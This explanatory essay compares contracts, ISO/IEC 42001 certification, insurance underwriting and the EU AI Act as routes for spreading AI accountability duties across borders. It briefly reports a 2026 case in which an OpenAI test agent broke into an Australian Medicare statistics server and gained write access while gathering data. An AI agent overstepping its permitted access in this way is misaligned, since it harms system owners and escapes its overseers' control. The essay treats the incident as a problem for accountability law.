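# Can Contracts and Private Standards Spread AI Accountability Rules Faster Than Legislation?

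## What is being compared, and what counts as spreading a rule

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or changing files, with limited human direction. Companies sell and run agents across borders, but the law on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes is mostly national and slow to change. Businesses also make rules for one another through contracts, published standards and certification by outside auditors. The question is whether these private rules can spread accountability duties between countries faster than legislation can.

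Suppose a Canadian software company builds an agent that screens job applicants and writes to them, and a Dutch recruitment agency uses it to hire nurses. The agent misreads a batch of foreign licences and withdraws job offers from forty nurses in Kenya, some of whom have already resigned from their old posts. The Canadian company is the provider, which builds or sells the system, and the Dutch agency is the deployer, which uses it. The nurses are third parties, who lose wages because of the mistake but have no contract with either company. They might look to Canadian, Dutch or Kenyan law, none of which was written with such a case in mind.

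A simpler version happened in 2026. In an internal OpenAI test, an agent assigned to find figures on Australian spending on medicines broke into a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained enough access to write files to the server (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The break-in took place on 18 June, and OpenAI says it discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August. The government department involved learned of it by email on 10 September (White, 2026, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI was both provider and deployer, and the injured party was a government with its own investigators, which the forty nurses would not have.

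### The duties in question

An accountability norm is a rule about who must prevent, record, explain or pay for the harm an AI system does. For AI agents, most of the argument concerns four duties: to keep logs, to name a responsible person, to report incidents and to compensate. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out the first three in detail. It applies them to "high-risk" systems, which include many recruitment tools but exclude many ordinary agents.

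Logs are the automatic record of what the system did. *Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events over their whole lifetime, so that people can trace a risk or a substantial change back to its source. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The usual log of an AI system covers inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, that is too little where people and the system share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was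 meant to be checking. A log of the nurses' case might show forty withdrawal letters but not whether a recruiter had told the agent to send them without asking.

The duty to name a responsible person exists so that someone can intervene. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, but that wording does not require the deployer to tell outsiders who those people are.

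Incident reports go to a public authority. The Commission says their purpose is to detect risks early and ensure accountability, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission's text of *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits did not apply to the Australian case, but they are a useful comparison. Because they run from awareness, they would not have covered the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything, but the 30 days that followed were twice the ordinary limit. The provider reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, so it is not obvious which authority should receive a report of an incident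 that occurred in Kenya.

Compensation is the duty the nurses would care about most. It usually rests on older, more general law, such as negligence and product liability, and the details vary by country. The other duties support it indirectly, since a claimant needs to learn that something went wrong, find out who was in charge and obtain the record. The question of compensation came up immediately in the Medicare case, when Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) included the line "Who pays when an AI agent goes rogue?"

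### How each kind of rule comes to bind a company

A statute binds people whether or not they agree to it. It specifies whom it covers and from what date, and it normally gives an authority the power to punish breaches. It can also apply to companies based abroad. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act applies globally to businesses that place AI systems on the EU market, so being based in Canada does not exempt the company in the example.

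A contract binds those who sign it and, with narrow exceptions, nobody else. The Dutch agency could insist that the provider keep logs for two years, name a contact, report faults within 48 hours and pay for losses, but the nurses would not be parties to that contract, however generous its terms. The contract will usually contain a governing-law clause, which names the country or state whose law decides disputes about it. It may also contain a flow-down clause, which obliges a party to impose the same duty on its own suppliers or customers, and so passes the duty along a chain of companies that may not deal with each other directly. Overriding mandatory rules limit the parties' freedom, because a court applies them whatever law the parties chose. Contracts can also shrink a duty. Anthropic's consumer terms, for instance, cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the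 customer paid (Treude 2026, *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*).

A voluntary standard is a published specification that nobody has to follow unless a law or a contract requires it. The word may confuse lawyers, since in legal theory a "standard" is an open-ended test such as reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, point out that technical and management standards are closer to what lawyers call rules, because they set out specific steps in advance. Committees of experts and interested parties usually draft them by consensus, and companies adopt them mostly because of market pressure.

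The standard that matters most here is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. It is a management-system standard, meaning it covers how an organisation runs its processes. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and consider the effects on individuals and society. An annex lists "controls", the measures a company can take against those risks. A comparison table from the American standards agency NIST shows that they include dividing responsibilities between a company and its suppliers. The company then writes a statement of which controls it uses, and may leave some out if it documents why. None of the controls obliges a company to compensate anyone.

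European law can give a voluntary standard legal weight. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to draft a harmonised standard, checks the result against the statute and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may still comply in some other way, but if it follows the standard, the authorities must prove that it has broken the law. The Commission has requested standards on logging, among other subjects. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace these standards because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires of providers.

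A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a company, product or service meets specified requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates; separate certification bodies do the auditing. A certificate creates no duty to the public, but it matters because a customer or a law may require one and the company must keep satisfying the auditor to retain it.

Accreditation is formal recognition by another body that a certification body is competent and impartial. The accreditation body checks the auditor, and the auditor checks the recruitment agency. ISO does not make accreditation compulsory, and it adds that an unaccredited certification body is not necessarily disreputable. A buyer who sees a certificate therefore needs to look up both what it covers and whether anyone has vetted the body that issued it.

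ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not its products. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, warns that certification does not mean that the product itself is certified. ISO/IEC 42001 works in the same way. An auditor can confirm that the Canadian company has a policy, a risk assessment and a person in charge of each without learning how often the agent misreads a Kenyan nursing licence. To learn that, someone has to test the product, for example by giving the agent a thousand licences whose status is already known and counting its errors. ISO treats testing as a separate activity that determines an object's characteristics and is usually done by a laboratory.

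### Four stages

A rule has spread when companies outside the place where it was written act on it or can be held to it. It helps to distinguish four stages: someone publishes the rule, companies adopt it, it becomes binding on them, and someone enforces it. These stages can be far apart, as they are for log-keeping.

A rule is published once its text exists, even if it has not changed any agent's behaviour. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which includes a control on event logs, in December 2023. The AI Act, which includes an article on logging, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

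*Adopted.* The Canadian company builds automatic logging into its agent, and the Dutch agency stores the files. They may do this because customers ask for it, because their lawyers expect the Act to require it, or because logs help engineers find faults. If nothing obliges them to continue, they can stop at any time. The practice they adopt may also be weaker than the rule that inspired it. The ISO/IEC control, as Aviso Consultancy reproduces it, requires event logs while the system is in use but lets the company decide which other phases of the system's life to log.

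A logging clause binds the two companies from the day their contract takes effect. The Act's logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed both dates. The ISO/IEC standard has no start date of its own and binds a company only through a contract or law that refers to it.

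A rule is *enforced* when someone imposes consequences for having no logs. A Dutch regulator might demand them and issue a fine, the agency might sue the provider for breach of contract, or an auditor might withdraw a certificate. The nurses depend on this stage most, because a log is of little use to them if no court or authority can make the company hand it over.

The stages do not always come in this order. Companies usually take up a standard before anything compels them to, and many are never compelled. A statute can bind companies that have done nothing to prepare for it.

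The answer about speed depends on which stage is measured. The ISO/IEC control was published about seven months before the Act entered into force. A contract signed in December 2026 binds a year before the Act's duty does, but it covers two companies, while the Act will reach every provider of a listed system on the EU market on a single day. A customer can already sue over a missing log, while no regulator can yet enforce the Act's logging duty, because it has not begun. Comparing the standard's publication date with the date the Act's duty begins gives a lead of almost four years, but most of that lead comes from comparing different stages.

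### Four positions

Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards adapt faster and cross borders more easily than regulation, and that they are the best of the imperfect options available. Others hold that legislation spreads most of the rules through the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide or other states copy them. Sceptics accept that private rules spread quickly but say that much of their content is disclaimers and paperwork, and Treude's study of the terms of nine AI coding tools offers some evidence for this view. Still others doubt that a choice is necessary and favour laws that work through contracts and standards, as EU law is meant to do through harmonised standards.

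The disagreement is about speed, reach across borders, enforcement, whether companies change what they do, and how much room each route leaves for regulatory arbitrage. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a weaker rule applies without changing what the business does.

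## The case that private rules travel faster

The argument that private rules can spread faster than legislation depends on four claims: bodies outside government can write rules quickly and revise them as agents change, those rules cross borders without a treaty, buyers and insurers make companies adopt them, and the content of the rules amounts to accountability. Some of these claims can be true without the others. Wi-Fi, for example, is a private standard that spread around the world because people wanted it, but it does not assign responsibility to anyone.

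Mueller and Yoo come closest to defending all four. A group of insurers and researchers explains why companies might adopt the rules. The president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, has written with a contracts scholar about what will happen if nobody prepares rules for agents in advance.

### Standards compared with real governments

Mueller and Yoo use a "second-best" method, which compares standards, flaws included, with other institutions as they work in practice. They do not claim that standards are the ideal way to govern AI. The ideal, as they describe it, would be democratic, expert, precise enough to follow, quick to change and cheap to enforce, and they think no institution could be all of these at once. For example, consultation makes a rule more accountable but slower, and detail makes it easier to follow but quicker to go out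 of date. Their method is meant to avoid what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy, which is rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one.

For reasons of space, they mostly compare standards with traditional regulation, such as the AI Act and the AI statutes of some US states, which makes their case easier to argue. A law that sets the goal and leaves the detail to a standard fits neither category, yet the AI Act, their main example of regulation, does this for high-risk systems. They count the Act's reliance on standards in their favour, since it suggests that EU legislators also think standards bodies have the better experts.

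The comparison covers governance architecture (how a rule gets chosen), participation (who helps to write it), agility and scale. On architecture, they argue that a regulator who picks a bad specification binds everyone to the mistake. They cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government attempt to standardise hardware that would give law enforcement access to encrypted communications. Few companies adopted it, the researcher Matt Blaze published serious flaws in the design, and the government gave up within a few years. It is an odd example because companies could refuse the chip, which limited the damage.

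Wi-Fi is a better example. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had greater range and speed and won the market. Standards bodies compete as well. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, lost patience with slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, and set up the World Wide Web Consortium with other browser developers.

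Mueller and Yoo also consider laws that set a required result and let companies choose how to achieve it, as limits on air pollution do. They doubt that regulators could find equally simple measures of AI risk. When nobody yet knows the best rule, they agree with the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who advised governments to "let people make their own arrangements".

### Writing and revising quickly

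Mueller and Yoo say legislation is slow partly because consultations, impact assessments and reviews can take years, and a revision may need all of them again. Regulators also hear about new developments late because they do not work in the laboratories. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act for single-purpose systems. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft.

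Numbers written into law can also become outdated. The Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with considerably less computation.

A standards group needs no legal authority to convene, and its members include the people building the technology. Commerce between AI agents offers some evidence that this helps private rules spread quickly. The Legal Context Protocol, a project that wants to attach legal terms to deals between agents, reports on its page *The Problem* that by March 2026 companies had more than twenty protocols, or shared technical conventions, for agents that find services, negotiate prices and make payments. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released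 one, and Google and Shopify released another.

Mueller and Yoo accept that speed has drawbacks. In the 1980s ISO planned a complete set of network protocols, called Open Systems Interconnection, before the technology had settled. Many governments backed it, but engineers found it needlessly complicated. The IETF judged proposals by working implementations, and its protocols became the internet's. A premature safety standard could do more harm than a premature network standard, because it might persuade people that an unsafe system is safe. Hurrying also shuts people out, since majority votes and short comment periods favour companies with staff to spare, while open membership and consensus take longer. Mueller and Yoo propose designing standards bodies carefully, but that does not remove the trade-off.

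These precedents suggest that private bodies can be faster, but not that they always are. ISO, which now publishes the main management-system standard for AI, lost the contest over network protocols, and Berners-Lee left a private body because it was slow. The claim that private rules travel faster would fail if agent standards took as long as statutes to get from first draft to publication, or if they went longer without revision while agents kept changing. The EU amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, which sets a benchmark for revision.

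### Crossing borders

Mueller and Yoo argue that a state's rules usually apply only within its borders, while anyone anywhere can follow a published standard. A provider that builds to one widely accepted standard avoids making a different version for each country. Governments could achieve this too by agreeing on common laws. Mueller and Yoo grant that this would arguably work better, because an agreement could remove conflicting national laws, which a private body cannot do. But they do not expect governments to reach such an agreement, because international talks on privacy and data flows have often stalled.

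Another of their concessions weakens the argument more. Networks need common protocols to communicate, so anyone who wanted to join the internet had to adopt its standards. AI systems can follow different rules in different countries and still work. The Canadian company's recruitment agent would write to applicants just as fluently in a country where it kept no logs. Accountability norms therefore mostly lack the pressure that spread internet protocols around the world. The remaining incentive is the money a company saves by maintaining one version.

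Rivalry between states can also distort private standards, because governments want the prestige and commercial advantage of setting them. Mueller and Yoo repeat a *Wall Street Journal* report that representatives of Chinese companies were told to record proof that they had voted for Huawei's candidate in a leadership election at 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards. Mueller and Yoo argue that formal government control would be worse. They suggest giving governments a limited advisory role, like the one they have at ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names, but note that critics say this arrangement has made it less clear who holds authority there.

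The claim about borders can be tested because the same provider often sells in many countries. If a provider offered logs and incident notices only where a statute required them, that would be strong evidence that private rules were not spreading these practices. If it offered them everywhere, including in countries with no AI statute, private rules might be the cause, though EU law could indirectly produce the same pattern.

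### Why a company would adopt them

Companies adopt some standards because their products would otherwise not work with other companies' products. Mueller and Yoo admit that a standard against biased decisions is different, since complying costs money and may bring no quick return. They also admit that companies may move towards whichever body writes the weakest rules.

Supporters of private standards argue that companies accept stricter ones to ward off legislation. They also point out that discrimination, negligence and product liability laws already apply to AI, and that a company can cite its compliance with a standard as evidence, though not proof, that it took reasonable care. They add that the public would think badly of a company that chose a lenient standard over a demanding one.

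The threat of legislation and the risk of a lawsuit both come from the state, so neither is purely private. The threat of legislation works only while companies believe it. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, described the regulatory signals from Washington in May 2026 as "all gas, no brakes".

Large platforms need less help from legislators. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* suggests that marketplace agreements, payment contracts and the rules for connecting software may settle disputes about agents before courts or regulators do. A marketplace does not need a judge's permission to lock out an agent whose provider refuses its terms.

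Insurance could apply steadier pressure by putting a price on each safeguard, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The group includes people from insurers, universities and AI companies. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures agents and runs a standard for them called AIUC-1, so the company would gain from the system the paper recommends.

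Underwriting is the process of deciding whether to insure a customer and at what price. Insurers normally rely on records of past losses, but AI agents change too fast for those records to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues propose that the insurer test the agent, measure how heavily the customer uses it, and adjust for the customer's safeguards and industry. The insurer would then add a charge for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once, which is a serious risk because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

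An example with invented figures shows how a standard can lower an insurance premium. Suppose the Dutch agency's agent sends 100,000 messages a year, one in 10,000 wrongly withdraws a job offer, and each mistake costs €5,000. The agency should expect ten mistakes and a loss of €50,000 a year. Suppose a standard then requires a person to approve every withdrawal, and tests show that this cuts the rate to one in 50,000. The expected loss falls to €10,000. An insurer that trusts the audit can take much of the €40,000 difference off the premium, which gives the agency a reason to adopt the control if it costs less than the premium reduction.

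The standard would also shape the terms of the insurance policy. An insurer can agree to pay claims only if the customer keeps its safeguards running. It will also want logs, because many policies may exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, and without logs nobody can tell such a fault from one in the agency's own set-up. Trout and colleagues expect recognised standards to help courts decide what reasonable care requires, which would make losses from lawsuits easier to predict.

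The best-known precedent for private rules is electrical safety. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment and certify products. Insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover a product, and legislators later wrote the mark into law. In American anaesthesia, insurers and doctors pooled malpractice claims to work out safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid premiums 15 to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people consider the pooling of claims a major cause.

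Industrial accidents support the argument less well. Injury rates in the United States halved between 1926 and 1945 with the help of insurers' inspectors and safety engineers, but only after legislators had clarified who was liable and made workers' compensation insurance compulsory. Those laws gave insurers a financial reason to prevent accidents.

Trout and colleagues want to avoid repeating the history of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers kept their loss data to themselves and competed for customers instead of insisting on basic security. Trout's group argues that common minimum requirements might have spread multi-factor login sooner and weakened the wave of ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach.

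They therefore ask insurers to pool data on AI incidents, take audits into account when setting prices and write policies that cover agents explicitly. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, should encourage them to recognise particular standards, perhaps as a minimum condition of cover. Their requests to governments, chiefly those of the United States and Britain, are just as substantial:

- compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation;
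- clearer liability law;
- recognition of effective private standards in official guidance and public purchasing;
- a deadline for insurers to stop covering AI by default in policies that never mention it;
- public money behind the largest catastrophes, roughly those above $50 billion, which private insurers cannot absorb.

This private mechanism needs a lot of public action, and for now it is barely operating. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" coverage, meaning older policies that don't mention the risk and weren't priced for it. Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. Adopting a standard doesn't lower a company's premium if the insurer didn't consider agents when setting it, and a company whose policy excludes agents also loses its cover for them.

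More than 90% of business leaders in one survey wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more for it. The claim about adoption would be wrong if, once such policies were common, certified companies still paid the same premiums as uncertified ones and had no advantage in winning customers.

### Whether the content amounts to accountability

Mueller and Yoo distinguish standards from the lists of ethical principles that companies and governments have published over the past decade. A principle such as "transparency" gives an engineer little guidance, but a standard can specify a test, a form for disclosing a model's known limitations, or a procedure for reporting faults to the developer and its other customers. The people best able to write standards work in industry, where a newly qualified AI researcher can earn as much as $800,000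 a year, far more than a regulator can pay.

Those people also have an interest in what a standard leaves out. Large firms can employ full-time standards specialists, who may steer the text towards requirements that cost their employers little and burden smaller rivals. Consensus offers outsiders limited protection. In Mueller and Yoo's example, civil-society groups make up 15% of a body's participants. If most of those groups object, the body can still declare consensus after genuinely trying to resolve their objections. Mueller and Yoo would instead require agreement within each group of participants and have governments pay for poorer groups to take part. They add that chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers often want different things, and that companies capture legislators too.

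They still judge the leading body harshly. People mostly take part in ISO and IEC work through national standards organisations, so independent experts and civil-society groups have little direct influence. One of the Kenyan nurses would also have to pay ISO 199 Swiss francs to read ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the recruitment agency's certificate.

Mueller and Yoo leave enforcement partly to the state. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a company for deception if it falsely tells the public that it follows a standard. That deters false claims, but the agency can't use this power against a company that never claimed to follow the standard.

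Private rules for commerce between AI agents have spread quickly, but with little legal content. The Legal Context Protocol project says that none of the twenty-odd protocols deals with contract terms, disputes or enforceability. McCormack and David Hoffman, who teaches contract law at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote about this gap in April 2026 in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and the Courts Are Coming*. According to a summary in the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they predict that unless this gap is filled, courts and regulators will settle agents' disputes case by case, using doctrines designed for people, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results.

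The paper opens with a manufacturer that uses an agent to sign up suppliers. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer pay any claim a third party brings against a supplier, even when the supplier's own conduct caused the harm. Over one weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual.

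Under an old doctrine called ratification, a company that accepts the benefits of a deal, with notice of its terms, is bound by it. By the time anyone spots the clause, the manufacturer has ratified most of the deals, although no human has read them. It probably couldn't escape them by arguing that no human was present at the signing, either. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, appears to let two agents make a binding contract without human review, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

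Judges may cope better than McCormack and Hoffman fear. Hoffman notes in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technologies case by case before, and that whether this will be enough for agents is still an open question. Volume may make agents different, because a single error repeated across thousands or millions of deals could lead to class actions.

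McCormack and Hoffman doubt that ordinary market evolution, including competition between standards, will fill the gap. They want the organisations building agent commerce, and the institutions that support them, to create its legal infrastructure deliberately. McCormack has in mind payment firms, AI developers, online retailers and lawyers, with the AAA as a neutral convener. She argues that a non-profit with no stake in the volume of sales can fill that role, though the AAA administers the disputes that such deals produce.

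At a minimum, she wants agents to be able to find the terms of a deal at a known location, check them, and store a digital fingerprint of them with the payment. The Legal Context Protocol is a first attempt at this. She also wants companies to decide in advance how much authority an agent has. A reliable record would show the manufacturer exactly what it had agreed to but would not make the clause fairer.

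In that example a private rule reaches hundreds of companies in a weekend and moves the cost of harm away from whoever caused it. To judge whether private rules amount to accountability, one has to check whether a third party can use the terms, standards and insurance policies that companies have adopted to obtain a log, the name of a responsible person or money. Insurance comes nearest, because a liability policy can pay an injured outsider, but it normally pays only what the law already obliges the policyholder to pay. The claim is false if the other private rules offer the forty nurses nothing.

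## The case that legislation does the spreading

Mueller and Yoo's argument about borders rests largely on the money a provider saves by building one version of its product for every country. People who credit legislation start from the same saving, but point out that the single version has to satisfy the strictest large market the company sells in, so the company takes that market's statute abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article because the strict rules so often came from the EU.

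Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four things the phrase has since come to cover. Some EU laws apply directly to companies abroad. Legislators in other countries copy EU laws. Companies voluntarily apply EU rules to their worldwide business, which is what Bradford mainly meant. The EU also gets its rules into treaties and technical standards, and other countries then adopt those rules into their own law.

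Showing that a law applies abroad takes different evidence from showing that companies choose to follow it where it doesn't apply. The AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU and foreign providers whose systems produce output used there. If the Canadian company keeps logs for the Dutch recruitment agency, it is obeying a law that covers it. If a private hospital in Nairobi buys the same agent to hire nurses for its own wards, the sale has no connection to the EU. If the company still gives the hospital logs that meet the EU standard, it has chosen to apply the rule abroad.

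### Market, capacity, strictness and escape

Bradford argues that companies will do this under five conditions: the EU's market is large, the EU has the capacity to write and enforce rules, the rules are strict, their targets are "inelastic", and the product is "non-divisible". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted the conditions to AI while the Act was still a draft.

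A large EU market keeps companies from leaving, and if it is also large compared with the rest of the world, it makes building everything to EU rules worthwhile. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), which argues that the Act burdens American companies too heavily, notes that they are the leading suppliers of AI to the EU. They therefore have a lot to lose by leaving. But the Act's strict duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Siegmann and Anderljung put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. An agent that books travel or tidies spreadsheets faces few of these duties, however many Europeans use it.

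The EU's capacity to enforce the AI Act is weaker than the Act's penalties suggest. The worst breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Yet the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra staff for enforcement, while the larger data protection authorities employ hundreds. Even those authorities struggled to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Regulators issued an estimated 91 fines in its first year and had reached 990 by the end of 2021. But many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major cases referred there were still unresolved.

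Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has barely begun. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from companies and access to their models. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), the office had not pursued any company by the end of that month. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main companies building agents, about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

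The EU's AI rules are stricter than most. The United States has no general federal AI law, and the largest fine under South Korea's AI law is about €21,000. China goes further than the EU in some areas, requiring labels on AI-generated content and registration for generative AI services. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that Chinese rules would spread through companies as EU rules might, because foreign companies often already make separate products for China. The EU has postponed its own strictest duties, which Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) had warned would weaken the Brussels effect.

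A target is inelastic if it can't easily escape the rule by going elsewhere. Investors can move their money out of Europe, but residents rarely move to avoid a regulation. The Dutch agency can't avoid the Act by renting an agent that runs on a server in Canada, though it could go back to human recruiters. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that alternative to fade as companies built AI into their work. The Commission estimated that the rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Some investors estimated AI companies' profit margins at 50–60%, which would leave room to absorb either increase.

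Sellers have more freedom than buyers because they can delay a release. The largest provider of open-source models held back EU releases in 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulatory risk, according to the FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere*. In a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms that the institute cites, nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply. The survey combines EU and UK developers, so it is a poor measure of the Act's own effect. Still, a provider that doesn't release a model in the EU has no EU version to sell in other markets, such as Nairobi.

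### One version or two

Non-divisibility means that a company cannot separate what it sells in the EU from what it sells elsewhere, or can do so only at great expense. Siegmann and Anderljung turn this into a comparison of profits outside the EU. Leaving out some smaller costs, a company will sell its EU version everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is what the company earns outside the EU from the compliant version, and V₁ is the running cost of compliance for those customers. R₂ is what it would earn there from a version that ignores EU rules. V₂ is the running cost of meeting local rules, F is the one-off cost of meeting them, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The one-off cost of meeting EU rules appears on neither side, because a company that stays in the EU pays it anyway.

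D depends mostly on how early in development the two versions split, or "fork". A developer chooses data, trains a model on it, adjusts the model, tests it and puts it behind an interface. If a rule changes the training data, two versions may need two training runs. If it only requires a notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, the developer can show the notice only to European users. Tesla once used a software update to restrict Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, only in Europe.

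An agent consists of a trained model and the software around it, which gives the model tools, sets its permissions, records its actions and determines when to ask a person. Most accountability duties concern that software or the company's procedures. Companies can create separate European versions of these late in development, which makes the duties easy to confine to Europe.

The result can go either way, as some invented figures show. Suppose the Canadian company earns €5 million a year outside the EU with either version, and no other country's rules cost it anything. Storing logs for those customers costs €60,000 a year, while maintaining and testing a second version without logs would cost €150,000. Logging everywhere leaves €4.94 million, against €4.85 million with two versions, so the Nairobi hospital gets logs. Now suppose the company also employs people to check every withdrawn job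 offer. Extending the checks beyond the EU would cost €900,000 a year, while switching them off outside the EU would cost €10,000. Limiting the checks to the EU leaves €4.99 million, against €4.1 million with checks everywhere, so the hospital doesn't get them.

Duties with a one-off cost therefore spread more easily than duties that need more staff for every new customer. Siegmann and Anderljung expected requirements for record-keeping, risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread, and were less sure about human oversight. A quality management system, for example, might cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and a company that has one for Europe has little reason to run a worse one elsewhere. Rules on training data could favour a single version, because separate versions would have to diverge early in development, but they also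 require data that suits the place of use, which could force a company to make several.

The Act also divides its duties between provider and deployer, and only the provider's duties can be built into the product. The deployer is responsible for keeping the logs and supervising the agent. The hospital in Nairobi might therefore delete the logs every night and turn the approvals off, even if the agent it receives can log everything and ask for approval before each rejection.

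AI agents give providers a reason to sell a single version everywhere, because an agent's customer and the consequences of its actions may be in different places. A provider that sells two versions must know which customers fall under EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would be cheap, since a company could check a customer's internet address or sell the EU version through a European app store. But a firm in Toronto can set an agent to write to applicants in Rotterdam, and OpenAI's test agent got into an Australian government server although no Australian had hired it. A provider that can't predict where its agent will act takes a legal risk by selling a version that would be unlawful in Europe. How seriously it takes that risk will depend on whether European regulators fine anyone.

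An outside contributor to The Brussels Times argued in *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* that global companies may find it too complex and inefficient to run separate AI governance systems for different markets. The contributor acknowledged, however, that some American firms had responded to earlier EU laws with Europe-only versions.

### The forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the Act abroad and that other states would copy parts of it. The table shows their forecast for companies alongside the date each rule starts to apply, because forecasts about compliance are hard to check before then.

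| Rule or product | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | When the EU rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | August 2028 |
| Hiring and management of workers | Plausible | December 2027 |
| General models that others build on | Likely for some | Already in force |
| Notices that people are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but a weak effect | August 2026 |
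| Credit scoring, policing and other regional or government uses | Unlikely | December 2027 |
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | Mostly unlikely | Already in force |

The arguments were closely balanced for recruitment, the business of the Canadian company's agent. Bad publicity over an Amazon CV-screening tool that favoured men might push companies towards the strictest rules available, and international job platforms such as LinkedIn would find it expensive to split their systems by region. But the traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions, so a company might train separate versions anyway.

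General-purpose models offer the best early check on this forecast. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for such models, according to Hajdari in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*, a Euronews report on research by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. That fits the forecast, but the companies wanted to keep their access to the European market, so it is weak evidence about how they treat customers elsewhere.

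### About 96 companies

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news and information company's charitable arm, has also counted how many companies mention the Act. Its main report with UNESCO, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies, and the separate analysis that Hajdari describes covers 2,973. The researchers gathered annual reports, policies and web pages and had a language model fill in a questionnaire for each company, using only what the documents stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. The sample leans towards large employers and industries where AI poses more risk to workers.

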